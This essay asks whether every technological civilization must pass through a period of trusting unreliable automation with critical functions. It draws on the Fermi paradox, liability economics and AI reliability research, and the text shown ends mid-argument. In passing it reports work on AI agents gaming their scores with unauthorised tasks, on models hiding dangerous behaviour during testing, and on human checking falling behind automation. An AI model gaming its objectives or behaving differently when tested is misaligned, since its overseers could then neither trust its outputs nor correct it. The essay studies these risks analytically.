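# Must every technological civilization pass through a phase of widespread but unreliable automation?

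## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some writers on the future of civilizations hold that any society that automates its work will pass through a dangerous middle period. Its machines will be good enough for people to put them in charge of power grids, weapons and air traffic, but not yet reliable enough for the job. The idea draws on safety engineering, artificial intelligence (AI) research, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, where astronomers have long asked what might end a civilization early.

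An early case of reliance on unreliable automation comes from the Cold War. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches falsely reported five incoming missiles after its sensors picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as such to his superiors. Turchin and Denkenberger cite his decision in a short passage on nuclear near misses in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, their 2018 survey of the ways AI could end civilization. They count computer errors among the main causes of such incidents and credit people who stepped in quickly with averting war. The Soviet Union had put the system into use, with millions of lives depending on it, before it could reliably distinguish sunlit clouds from missiles.

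### Capability, reliability and the window

Warning of nuclear attack is a critical function, meaning work whose failure endangers many people's lives or the systems they depend on, such as power, water, food supply or air traffic. A machine's fitness for such work depends on its capability, reliability and robustness. Capability is what the machine can do at its typical or best performance, which testers usually express as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at a task in ordinary use, including how rarely it fails badly. Robustness is how well it maintains its performance when conditions change, parts fail or someone tries to make it fail.

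A system can be highly capable without being reliable or robust. Suppose a warning system gives one reading a minute and errs once a year. It is right 99.9998% of the time, which is superb as a measure of capability. But if the one error is a false report of a nuclear attack, the system is not reliable enough for its job, because the average gives a catastrophic mistake the same weight as a trivial one. If the error occurs whenever the sun, clouds and satellite line up in a way nobody tested, the underlying weakness is a lack of robustness.

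The trust threshold is the level of performance at which people actually hand a function over to a machine. It depends on prices, pressures and habits as much as on engineering. The safety threshold is the level of reliability and robustness at which handing the function over no longer adds serious risk, whether or not anyone knows what that level is. The window is the time between crossing the trust threshold and crossing the safety threshold. If people hand a function over in year 10 and the machine becomes safe in year 25, the window lasts fifteen years. If they wait until year 30, there is no window, and they have waited five years longer than safety required. A society is in the window when many of its critical functions are in their own windows at the same time.

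A recent argument among software engineers involves the same distinctions. Boris Tane, who has started a company on the premise, proposes putting AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) "on call", so that they respond first when a computer system breaks down and call a human only when they get stuck. Tane holds that agents can already do most of this work, which is a claim about capability. He also predicts that most teams will decline, which is a guess about the trust threshold. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, answers that an agent on call is in effect an automatic control system, and that AI agents are arguably the most complex software anyone has built. Hochstein's worry is about reliability and robustness, and a high success rate on past breakdowns would not settle it.

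### Three claims in one

People who claim that every technological civilization must go through a phase of widespread but unreliable automation usually make two other claims as well, and the evidence for each of the three is different.

- The Earth claim: human civilization is in the window now, or is entering it.
- The universal claim: nearly every technological civilization would go through a window of its own. That would make the window a convergent stage, one that civilizations with different origins nearly all reach because the same pressures act on each.
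- The lethal claim: the window can end a civilization.

The universal claim is the main subject here. Each of the three claims can be true without the next. Humans might be in the window because of something peculiar to them, such as rivalry between states, while more patient species elsewhere avoid it by waiting. Or every species might go through the window and survive, with better engineering after some terrible accidents.

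Even the claim about Earth is easy to support with the wrong evidence. In mid-November 2026, Americans lost access to bank accounts, flights and email in rapid succession. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, judged that the outages probably had no common cause. AI contributed indirectly to some of them. Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, describes technical staff hurrying to fix security flaws that AI had found, and some of the fixes brought systems down. The outages are good evidence that people depend on automated systems and feel it at once when those systems stop, but they do little to show that anyone had handed a critical function to an AI too early, because the failures were mostly in conventional software undergoing maintenance.

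### The Great Filter

Together, the universal and lethal claims bear on the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues over lunch in 1950 where all the extraterrestrials were. The paradox is that there seem to be so many places for them to come from, yet we have seen no visitors and no signals. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts about 100 billion stars in the galaxy and about 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe, with many planetary systems far older than Earth's. The economist Robin Hanson gave the paradox its usual modern form in *The Great Filter* (1998), which lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. They include a suitable star system, the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sex, tool-using animals and the present human stage. As far as anyone can see, nothing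 has completed the ninth step, an explosion of colonization, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. The Great Filter is whatever makes it so. Humans may have been lucky enough to pass the filter already, but if it lies ahead, they have no reason to expect better luck than everyone else had.

Only a stage that almost every civilization passes through could be a filter of the second sort. Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because some civilizations would escape them by chance, and a single expanding civilization could reach every planet in the galaxy within a few million to twenty million years. A temporary collapse would not be enough either, because a species on a planet a billion years older than Earth could collapse a thousand times and still have reached us long ago.

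Let *u* be the fraction of civilizations that enter the window and *d* the fraction of those that die in it. The fraction that survives is then 1 − *ud*. Suppose a galaxy produces a million technological civilizations. If *u* is 0.9, 100,000 of them survive because they never enter the window, even if it kills every civilization that does. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, *u* and *d* must each exceed 0.999999. So the window could be very common and very dangerous, and matter enormously on Earth, without explaining the silence of the sky.

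### From Sagan to Amodei

As early as 1965, the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned that developing civilizations face profound crises, one of which might prove fatal, and gave the creation of artificial intelligent beings as an example. Charbonneau (2024), in *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*, recounts this warning and is wary of it. In Charbonneau's account, scientists who lived under the threat of nuclear war came to project their worries about Earth onto the rest of the universe and treat them as predictions. The criticism applies to every later version of the universal claim, since all of them generalize from one planet. Fears that began on Earth could still be correct about other civilizations, but showing this would take a separate argument.

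In 1978, the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that humanity was passing through a "technological adolescence", a phrase that caught on. He listed its dangers as national antagonisms, nuclear arsenals, growing populations, the gap between rich and poor, shortages of food and resources, and damage to the environment, but did not include unreliable machines. His purpose was hopeful. A society slightly less advanced than ours would have no radio astronomy, so any message we received would probably come from a much older one, and its arrival alone would prove that some civilization had survived adolescence. Sagan and colleagues estimated that the galaxy had around a million technical civilizations, though they admitted that such estimates were little better than guesses. They thought it premature to conclude from the lack of signals that such civilizations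 were doomed.

Sixteen years later, Sagan (1994) retold the story in *Pale blue dot* as a "time of perils" brought on by science, in which some civilizations place limits on what may be done and survive, while others perish. Sagan's stage is therefore close to universal, but it destroys only some civilizations, so by Bostrom's standard it could not be the Great Filter.

Turchin and Denkenberger come much closer to describing the window. They sort possible catastrophes by the power of the AI involved, from narrow AI (good at particular tasks), through "young" AI that is slightly above human level and improving itself, to mature AI that has taken over the world. Their table also sorts catastrophes by who or what is at fault. Under narrow AI, it lists "accident in critical infrastructure", which they attribute to human error, and "early adoption of untested AI solutions", which they attribute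 to people taking risks that look rational to them. These people accept a small chance of a very large loss for private gain, and ignore that many others are making the same bet. Bets like these could put the trust threshold below the safety threshold. Turchin and Denkenberger also expect society to become more dependent on computers. Power generation, transport and food production could once run without computers, but as computerization continues, they expect that switching the computers off would leave people without food, heating or medicine.

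But failures of narrow AI are a small part of their scheme, and most of the scenarios they develop at that level involve malicious software or weapons, so the problem is vulnerability to attack more than ordinary unreliability. They doubt that a virus confined to one domain could cause extinction. They expect the danger to peak later, between the first self-improving AI and the moment an AI gains global power. They write about Earth and do not argue that other civilizations would go through the same sequence.

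The radio astronomer Michael Garrett makes that argument, or at least reaches its conclusion, in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He proposes that AI typically ends technical civilizations before they can establish themselves on more than one planet. Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of civilizations transmitting by radio at any one time. The equation multiplies the rate of star formation by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life and so on) and then by *L*, the number of years for which a civilization transmits. Garrett takes 0.1 for the astronomical factors combined and an optimistic 0.1 for the biological and social ones, which gives *N* ≈ 0.01 *L*. If AI limits *L* to between 100 and 200 years, only one or two civilizations are transmitting in the whole galaxy, so it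 is unsurprising that nobody has heard them.

The fit between this figure and the silence is weak evidence for the hypothesis. As Garrett acknowledges, biologists suggest values for the middle factors that are many orders of magnitude smaller, and with those values the galaxy could be silent even if civilizations lasted for millions of years. The universal claim is also a premise, since Garrett starts by assuming that AI, and later superintelligence, arises naturally in other technical civilizations.

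Most of the danger Garrett describes comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses its makers. In one scenario that comes earlier, rival groups build AI into weapons and real-time defence decisions, and the speed of those decisions escalates a conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. This is the part of the paper closest to a phase of widespread but unreliable automation, although the danger comes more from the AI's speed than from its errors. Such a war also makes a better filter than superintelligence does. Garrett observes that a machine civilization would be especially well adapted to space travel, so a superintelligence that destroyed its makers might itself spread and become visible, whereas a war that destroyed both would leave nothing to see.

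Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, revived Sagan's phrase in January 2026 in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei calls the present "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He warns that such systems might pursue their own aims, that terrorists or other small groups might use them for destruction, that a state or company might use them to seize power, that they might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, and that rapid change might destabilize society in ways nobody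 foresees.

Near the end of the essay, Amodei imagines the same story on "thousands of worlds". His closest thing to an argument for this is that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that someone was probably bound to find it once humans had the transistor. The recipe would presumably be as simple on other planets. But this bears on whether a civilization builds powerful AI, not on whether it trusts weaker machines too soon. Amodei also doesn't think the passage is usually fatal. He rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable and thinks humanity's chances are good if people act carefully.

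Garrett and Amodei therefore support the idea of a dangerous stage, but not this particular one. The window opens as soon as machines are good enough for people to rely on, which requires far less capability than superintelligence or Nobel-level work. A civilization could go through it without ever building anything Amodei would call powerful. The two ideas overlap somewhat, because Amodei also warns that dangerous behaviour may stay hidden in testing and appear only in large-scale use. A very capable system with that defect could cross the trust threshold well before the safety threshold. But it is disputed whether the window would still be open when machines become that capable.

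### Four positions

Those who have thought about the universal claim can reasonably end up in any of four places.

- The phase cannot be avoided, because people anywhere will hand work to machines that are cheap and usually right, and the worst failures are too rare to show up before they do.
- Competence brings robustness with it: a machine able to run a power grid or an army unaided must already cope with surprises, so the window is short or never opens.
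- It depends on the civilization, since a species with different institutions, or one that made its inventions in a different order, might wait for safety where humans did not.
- The phase begins but never ends, because every gain in reliability leads people to hand over harder work, and the safety threshold moves away as the machines approach it.

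## The case that the phase cannot be avoided

To show that the phase is unavoidable, one must show both that unreliable machines come before reliable ones and that people widely put the unreliable ones in charge of critical functions. Four arguments address different parts of this claim, so an objection can defeat one without defeating the others.

### A slightly worse machine comes first

The argument from continuity began in a debate about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Some researchers expected that, before AI had changed the world much, a small group would make a breakthrough to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued instead that somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work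 out how to build. He thought this AGI would still transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better version would.

Christiano made the prediction measurable. In what he calls a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the present doubling time at about 25 years, or just under 3% growth a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be much faster than present growth, and Christiano's point is that the world would already be in upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived.

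History mostly supports the premise. Alexander points out that British economic output grew smoothly through the Industrial Revolution and that many individual technologies also improved gradually. Christiano concedes that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception. He thinks the best argument against his view is that a small biological difference made humans enormously more powerful than chimpanzees, and that an AI at the chimpanzee's level might be nearly useless. He replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas engineers try to make each version of a machine as useful as they can.

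If Christiano is right, a capable machine is preceded by a worse one that is still worth using for something. This does not establish a phase of unreliable automation, because the earlier machine might be slower, narrower or more expensive rather than less reliable. A pocket calculator does far less than a modern computer but is extremely reliable at what it does. The argument also has to assume that reliability improves gradually, so that before engineers build a controller that fails once in a million hours, they will build one that fails once in ten thousand. That assumption seems fair, since engineers usually find and remove faults one at a time.

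The larger gap in the argument is that a machine can exist without being used. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the same debate, observes that AI below the superhuman level will bring massive economic and social change unless it is somehow not used in practice. That exception looks unlikely for AI in general. But a society could use the worse machine to write advertisements and translate novels while keeping it away from the power grid, and its progress would be just as continuous. Continuity therefore gives a society the opportunity to make the mistake of relying on the worse machine for critical work, but doesn't explain why it would.

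### The adopter does not pay for all the errors

The obvious reason is cost. Suppose a task costs 100 when a human does it and 5 when a machine does, but the human gets it wrong 0.1% of the time and the machine 2%. Anyone choosing between them should add to each price the expected loss from errors, which is the error rate times the loss per error. Which option is cheaper depends on whose losses are counted.

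| Loss counted per error | Cost per task, human | Cost per task, machine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 102 | 45 | machine |
| 4,900 | 104.9 | 103 | machine, barely |
| 10,000 | 110 | 205 | human |

If each error causes 10,000 of damage in total but the adopter bears only 2,000 of it, the adopter will install the machine and save 57 per task, while society as a whole loses 95 per task. This can happen even when the adopter is competent and careful and knows both error rates exactly.

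The break-even point is the price difference divided by the difference in error rates, (100 − 5) / (0.02 − 0.001), or 5,000 per error. An adopter who bears less than that chooses the machine. Solving the same inequality for the error rate gives a trust threshold. An adopter who bears 2,000 per error will accept any machine that errs less than 4.85% of the time, while one who bears the full 10,000 will wait until the rate falls to 1.05%. As the machine's error rate falls from 4.85% to 1.05%, people use it although it does more harm than good.

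Even 1.05% is ten times the human error rate. Making adopters pay in full therefore moves the trust threshold closer to human reliability, but not all the way, because a large enough saving can justify some extra errors. The difference almost disappears when losses are very large. At 10 million per error, a fully liable adopter would tolerate only about one extra error in 100,000 tasks.

With these stakes in critical functions, the decision to automate depends on how much of the loss the adopter bears. One reason to expect that share to be small is that nobody can lose more than they have. A company worth 50 million that causes damage of 10 billion can pay at most half of one percent of it, however strict the law. Competition adds to the pressure to automate. A firm that voluntarily counted the whole loss and kept its human staff would spend 102 per task on its own books, while a rival that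 automated would spend 45. Turchin and Denkenberger describe private bets on untested AI that have this form.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just productive enough for firms to adopt them and displace workers, but not productive enough to make anyone much richer. The machine in the middle row of the table is an example, since it saves its owner less than 2%. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they attribute the slower growth of employment in recent decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker creation of new tasks for people and slower productivity growth. Widespread so-so automation would have effects like these. The paper is about jobs and wages, and its data do not measure danger. But it shows that a machine can be adopted without being good, because it only has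 to beat the human on the adopter's costs, perhaps by very little. When part of the harm falls on outsiders, a machine that is so-so for its owner can be much worse for everyone else.

How far markets push in this direction is less clear than the example suggests. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), the economist Gabor Pinter models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between the firm's work and an unauthorised task that raises its own score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Investors ignore their own effect on that probability because one firm's agents hardly change it. In the single-sector version of the model, firms can therefore install too much AI, and a small coordinated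 cut would leave people better off.

But Pinter also finds an opposing effect. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives an agent that partly values its firm's profits a reason to divert less. In a numerical example with two sectors, the market builds too little AI in one. The model is not about error rates, because Pinter counts work towards the wrong goal as diversion but not honest attempts that fail. But it shows that spillovers alone don't determine whether a market will use too much AI.

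Liability law, compulsory insurance, and a regulator who can close the plant can also raise the adopter's share of the loss, as can direct damage to the adopter's property, such as an airline losing its own aircraft in a crash. If these bring the share above the break-even point, the adopter keeps the human. I expect them to work best for losses large enough to notice and small enough for somebody to pay, which excludes the catastrophes that matter most here.

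### Machines multiply faster than people can check them

An adopter could also keep the machine and have someone check its work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that this gets harder as AI improves, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result.

The model orders all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and each task *i* has two costs.

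- The cost to automate is c_A = *i*/*K*, where *K* is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI can draw on. As *K* grows, this cost falls for every task.
- The cost to verify is c_H = *wt*/*S*. Here *w* is the wage of the human checker, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. A compiler exposes some programming errors in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show itself.

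A task is worth automating when c_A, the cost of automating it, is below the wage *w*. It is affordable to verify when c_H, the cost of checking it, is below *B*, the most that anyone will pay for the check. Tasks that meet both conditions make up the "verifiable share". Tasks that meet only the first fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where a machine is worth using but its work is too expensive to check.

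The share of tasks worth automating is *wK*, up to a maximum of 1, so with enough computing power, every task is worth automating. The share that people can afford to verify depends on wages, budgets, delays and experience, but not on *K*. Suppose the wage is 1 and people can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly along the line. When *K* is 0.4, 40% of tasks are worth automating, and half of those, 20% of all tasks, go unverified. When *K* doubles to 0.8, the unverified share doubles to 40%. Once *K* reaches 1, it stays at 50%.

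Catalini and colleagues expect the situation to get worse than that, because people lose experience over time. In their simplest version, people gain experience by doing the work or by practising in simulation, and lose a fixed fraction of it each year. When machines take over the routine work, the next generation of checkers never learns how to do it. They call this the "missing junior loop" and cite a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others. If delays are spread evenly across tasks in the example above, halving the stock of experience halves the share that people can verify, and the unverified share rises towards 75%. The remaining experts also help to automate their own work, since every correction they make becomes training data.

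The argument so far concerns what people can afford to check. Whether they go ahead without checking is a separate question, and the basic model more or less assumes that they do. Its test for automating a task compares the machine's running cost with the wage, 5 against 100 in the earlier example, and leaves out the cost of errors. Catalini and colleagues add a motive in an extension of the model, where a firm sets its checking budget by weighing the expense against the liability it actually faces. As that liability approaches zero, the budget falls to the minimum. The argument from checking therefore depends on the argument from incentives.

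The same extension implies that firms will hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for them, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and skip the checks where harm is diffuse and enforcement weak. If that is right, unverified work will grow outside the most dangerous jobs. But critical functions could still come to depend on it indirectly. One of the paper's examples is AI-written code that passes every functional test and carries a hidden vulnerability into the systems built on it. A grid operator could decline to put an AI in charge and still come to depend on software that nobody had properly examined.

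The result depends on several assumptions, the most important being that only humans can really check the machines' work. Firms will try to have AI check AI, and the cost of doing so falls as computing improves, just as the cost of automation does. Catalini and colleagues reply that a checker built like the AI it checks will share its blind spots. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent safeguards fail together because they have the same flaw. How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If a machine errs 2% of the time and a fully independent checker misses 2% of those errors, undetected errors remain in 0.04% of cases, which is better than the human's 0.1%. If shared flaws make the checker miss half of the errors, the figure rises to 1%. The model treats the correlation as large without deriving it, and the conclusion could reverse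 if the correlation were small.

The core model also takes the wage and the checking budget as given. Checking gets cheaper if automation throws many experts out of work and their wages fall, but more expensive if experts become scarce and their wages rise, which Catalini and colleagues think is likely. Some tasks are also much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the machine found it.

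Catalini and colleagues describe ways to shrink the runaway risk zone, so they do not present unverified deployment as inevitable. Liability can raise the budget for checking, simulated practice can rebuild experience, and better monitoring can reveal outcomes sooner. They argue that markets will not supply enough of these remedies unaided, partly because a firm that improves methods of checking pays the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit. I find that persuasive for an economy with weak liability, but it does not show that every economy must have weak liability.

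### A machine only has to seem good enough

So far, the adopter has known how often the machine fails. An adopter who underestimates the error rate can install the machine even when the human costs less, and full liability does not prevent this mistake. In the earlier case, the adopter bears the whole loss of 10,000 per error. The machine errs 2% of the time and costs 205 per task, so the adopter should keep the human at 110. But if the adopter believes that the error rate is 1%, the machine appears to cost 105, and the adopter installs it.

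In one cautionary short story, mistakes of this kind lead to catastrophe. A technology company replaces nearly all the architects at a firm with a chatbot that produces handsome designs. The buildings are miserable to live in, with basements in the wrong place and permanent black mould, but they are so cheap that the developer still makes a profit. Other industries copy the method. Investors need AI to look capable of replacing experts, and fewer and fewer experts remain to object. Eventually the government connects an AI early-warning system to its nuclear weapons. The system performed well in more than a million hours of simulated scenarios, but it mistakes a cluster of escaped balloons for incoming missiles, much as Soviet satellites mistook sunlit clouds in 1983. No one like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged that alarm false, is there to question the warning.

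A commentary on the story argues that this route to disaster requires much less of AI than the usual ones. The machine only has to be good enough to fool people, not to outwit them, and it could be well-meaning and still get them killed through incompetence. Better machines would not necessarily solve the problem, which lasts as long as hype grows faster than real capability. In the terms used here, the trust threshold depends on how good people think a machine is. If their estimates rise faster than its performance, they can hand over too much even while every machine is improving.

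The same author thinks the scenario very unlikely. It would require better AI than existed at the time of writing and a public much more willing to accept it, when many people already dislike technology companies. The author expects a backlash long before the end of the story, then regulation that would outlaw many of the steps. The story therefore depends on a small group of the very rich taking control of politics and the media, and the author doubts that any such group is strong enough. AI companies might also run out of investors first. These are good objections to the story as a forecast, but they are weaker against the mechanism, which could put one or two critical functions in the wrong hands without corrupting a whole society.

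There is some evidence for the mechanism. Catalini and colleagues cite field experiments in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave AI to management consultants. The consultants could not reliably tell the tasks it did well from similar-looking tasks it did badly, and they trusted it on some of the latter. AI skill doesn't match human intuitions about difficulty, so a person who sees it do something hard may reasonably but wrongly expect it to manage something easier.

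Overestimates can also do damage without any hype. Suppose ten organisations judge the same machine independently, and each has a 10% chance of overrating it enough to adopt it too soon. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Even if the ten estimates are right on average, the first adopter will tend to be an organisation that overrated the machine. If the machine saves money and its failures are slow to appear, the others then have to compete with that adopter.

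The general argument from misjudgment is weakest at this last condition. People who use a machine that fails 2% of the time will find out quickly, and most will adjust. False beliefs last only if the failures are rare, delayed or easy to blame on something else. Serious failures in critical functions may well be rare enough, though how far testing can expose them beforehand is a separate question.

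### Which arguments need human institutions

Much of the detail in these arguments is specific to humans. Another society might have no wages, limited companies, liability law or venture capital. The story of the chatbot architects depends most heavily on such arrangements, since its author had to add an oligarchy to make the plot work. The missing junior loop depends on the more basic fact that humans learn slowly, by doing, and then retire. A species that could copy an expert's skill directly into a novice would not have this problem.

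The argument from continuity requires the fewest assumptions. It should hold wherever inventors improve their machines step by step and an imperfect machine is already useful. Part of the argument from checking is equally general, because some delays don't depend on the checker's ability. If a flaw in a dam's design shows up only in a once-a-century flood, a cleverer inspector can study the plans and run simulations but cannot make the flood come sooner.

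The incentive argument applies even without money or courts, provided that several adopters compete and the harm from their failures spills over onto others. Catalini and colleagues describe rivalry between states this way. Each state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses to make its machines safer loses ground if the other carries on. Both then cut safety towards the minimum, although both would prefer that neither did. Rival hives or cities would be in the same position if they valued capability in the same way and could not make a binding agreement. The most optimistic adopter also tends to move first whenever there are several adopters, each free to act on its own judgment.

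Under those conditions, any society will probably hand some critical work to machines too early. A society that could bind its members to wait would escape competitive pressure, and one that acted as a single adopter could not pass its losses to anyone else. The single adopter would count the full loss of 10,000 per error and keep the human, unless it mistook a 2% error rate for 1%.

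## The case that competence brings robustness with it

A machine that goes wrong whenever something unusual happens is not very useful. People who doubt that every civilization must go through a phase of unreliable automation can argue from this in four ways. First, competence may include robustness by definition. Second, perfect performance may guarantee robustness. Third, buyers may refuse machines that lack it. Fourth, capable machines may create it by repairing faults and checking one another's work.

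### A machine that fails in storms cannot run a power grid

Running a power grid means keeping it going through storms, broken transformers and sabotage as well as on quiet days. A machine that can manage only the quiet days cannot do the job, so on this view any machine competent to run a grid must also be robust. Engineering usage lends this some support. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its concepts from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, and requires a robust system to perform stably across its "full operational envelope", meaning the whole range of conditions it has to work in.

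The argument is sound but limited. It rules out a future in which a civilization leaves everything to fragile machines for centuries, because machines that survived every crisis for that long without help could hardly be fragile.

But people can give a machine the work before it is competent in this full sense. Suppose that engineers have a grid controller that copes with ordinary days by year 10, with storms by year 18 and with deliberate attacks by year 25. An operator who keeps a trained crew on hand for storms and attacks can use the controller safely from year 10. An operator who sends the crew home in year 10 relies on an unreliable controller for fifteen years, and one who does so in year 18 relies on one for seven. In both cases the controller is running the grid before it is really competent to do so. By definition, this period can end by year 25, when a controller that can do the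 whole job is available, but its length depends on when the operator sends the crew home.

### A perfect machine is also a consistent one

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability for AI agents, meant to be independent of accuracy, the share of tasks an agent gets right. In an appendix they answer the objection that such measures are redundant because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. A model that is right 100% of the time is trivially consistent, and trivially well calibrated because it can claim complete certainty and never be wrong. They compare this with fairness, where a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair because errors on any group would pull accuracy below 100%.

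Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect model but call it "practically vacuous" for any other. The best current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder tests. Of two imperfect models with the same accuracy, one may always fail on the same tasks, which users can identify and stop giving it, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also score well on a test and then do much worse when someone rewords the questions.

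A defender of the objection can draw a good rejoinder from the researchers' own formula for consistency. The researchers run each task several times, take the share of runs *p* that succeed, and compute (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average over tasks. For a given average accuracy *a*, the result is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and that minimum is (2*a* − 1)². At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, so accuracy barely constrains consistency, but it rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Calibration behaves similarly, because an agent that always claims certainty and is right 99% of the time is overconfident by only one percentage point. So rising accuracy starts to force consistency and calibration up well before it reaches 100%.

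The defender can also object to the point about harder tests. A controller that runs a particular grid almost perfectly does not get worse at that job when researchers write a harder test. Whether people would then give it harder work is a separate question.

The rejoinder works for averages, which can hide the rare failures that matter most in critical functions, as with the warning system that errs once a year. A system that is right 99.9% of the time has a consistency score of at least 0.996, yet if it makes a thousand decisions a day it gets one wrong every day. If it claims certainty about all of them, nobody can tell which one to check. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for the same reason. (When they tested 15 models released over 24 months, they found only small gains in overall reliability.)

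The floor also holds only for the conditions under which the accuracy was measured. The defender could widen "accuracy" to cover storms and attacks and weight each error by the harm it does. A system with near-perfect accuracy in that sense would be safe, but this is the argument from definition again, and a buyer would not know from an ordinary test score whether the system had this broader accuracy.

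### Nobody buys an unreliable machine for critical work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also co-wrote the paper on agent reliability, reject the idea that capability guarantees reliability, but they expect little trouble for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will spread slowly wherever failure has serious consequences. They describe a recurring "capability-reliability gap", which they think mostly delays adoption because organisations want evidence before they rely on a machine.

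Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes their earlier survey of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern AI methods. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason, since simple models are easier to understand and test. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than two decades to improve because developers could not let them learn by crashing on public roads.

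Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get to run a factory. Unsafe companies can also lose out in the market. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results, and it did well, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit after a poor safety record.

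If buyers always behaved like this, the trust threshold would never fall below the safety threshold and no window would open. One of the essay's own examples shows that buyers can behave differently. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the case to explain why people are right to be slow to adopt complex models. But hospitals had already put the tool to use, despite their industry's strong reasons for caution, so the selection took place only after patients had been exposed to its errors.

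Trials in less critical work have a similar weakness, because they reveal only the faults that such work brings out. They would quickly expose a robot that steals paperclips, but a controller that has run a quiet rural power network for years may never have faced a coordinated attack, which is much more likely once it runs the national grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor list conditions under which their optimism might fail. Companies in the garment, meatpacking, steamboat, mining and early aviation industries often raced to cut safety because they could leave others to bear the costs, until regulation made the companies pay. Regulation has worked less well for social media, partly because it is hard to prove which harms a product caused. A company might also become so large that its failure would bring down civilization, and its later bankruptcy would not undo the damage. They exclude military AI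 from their analysis, so their argument would not cover the Soviet warning system of 1983.

With these exceptions removed, the argument is convincing for civilian work in which failures are easy to see and trace and the operator pays for most of the damage. In the earlier cost example, too, an operator who bears the whole loss and knows the error rates keeps the human. But critical functions include defence, and some of their worst failures would cost far more than any operator could pay. Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as the most likely outcome on Earth, achieved partly through regulation, and not as a law for every society.

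### Capable machines can repair and check one another

The remaining argument is that competence could produce robustness, because machines that are good at programming are also good at finding faults in programs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google has added language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to tools that look for flaws in software by feeding it unexpected inputs. Engineers can also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. As machines get better, they can find more faults before they harm anyone.

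Redundancy could help even more, because in theory it makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Suppose three checkers each err 1% of the time, and the system follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly two err is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the probability that all three err is 0.01³. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.03% of the time, so voting cuts the error rate by a factor of more than thirty.

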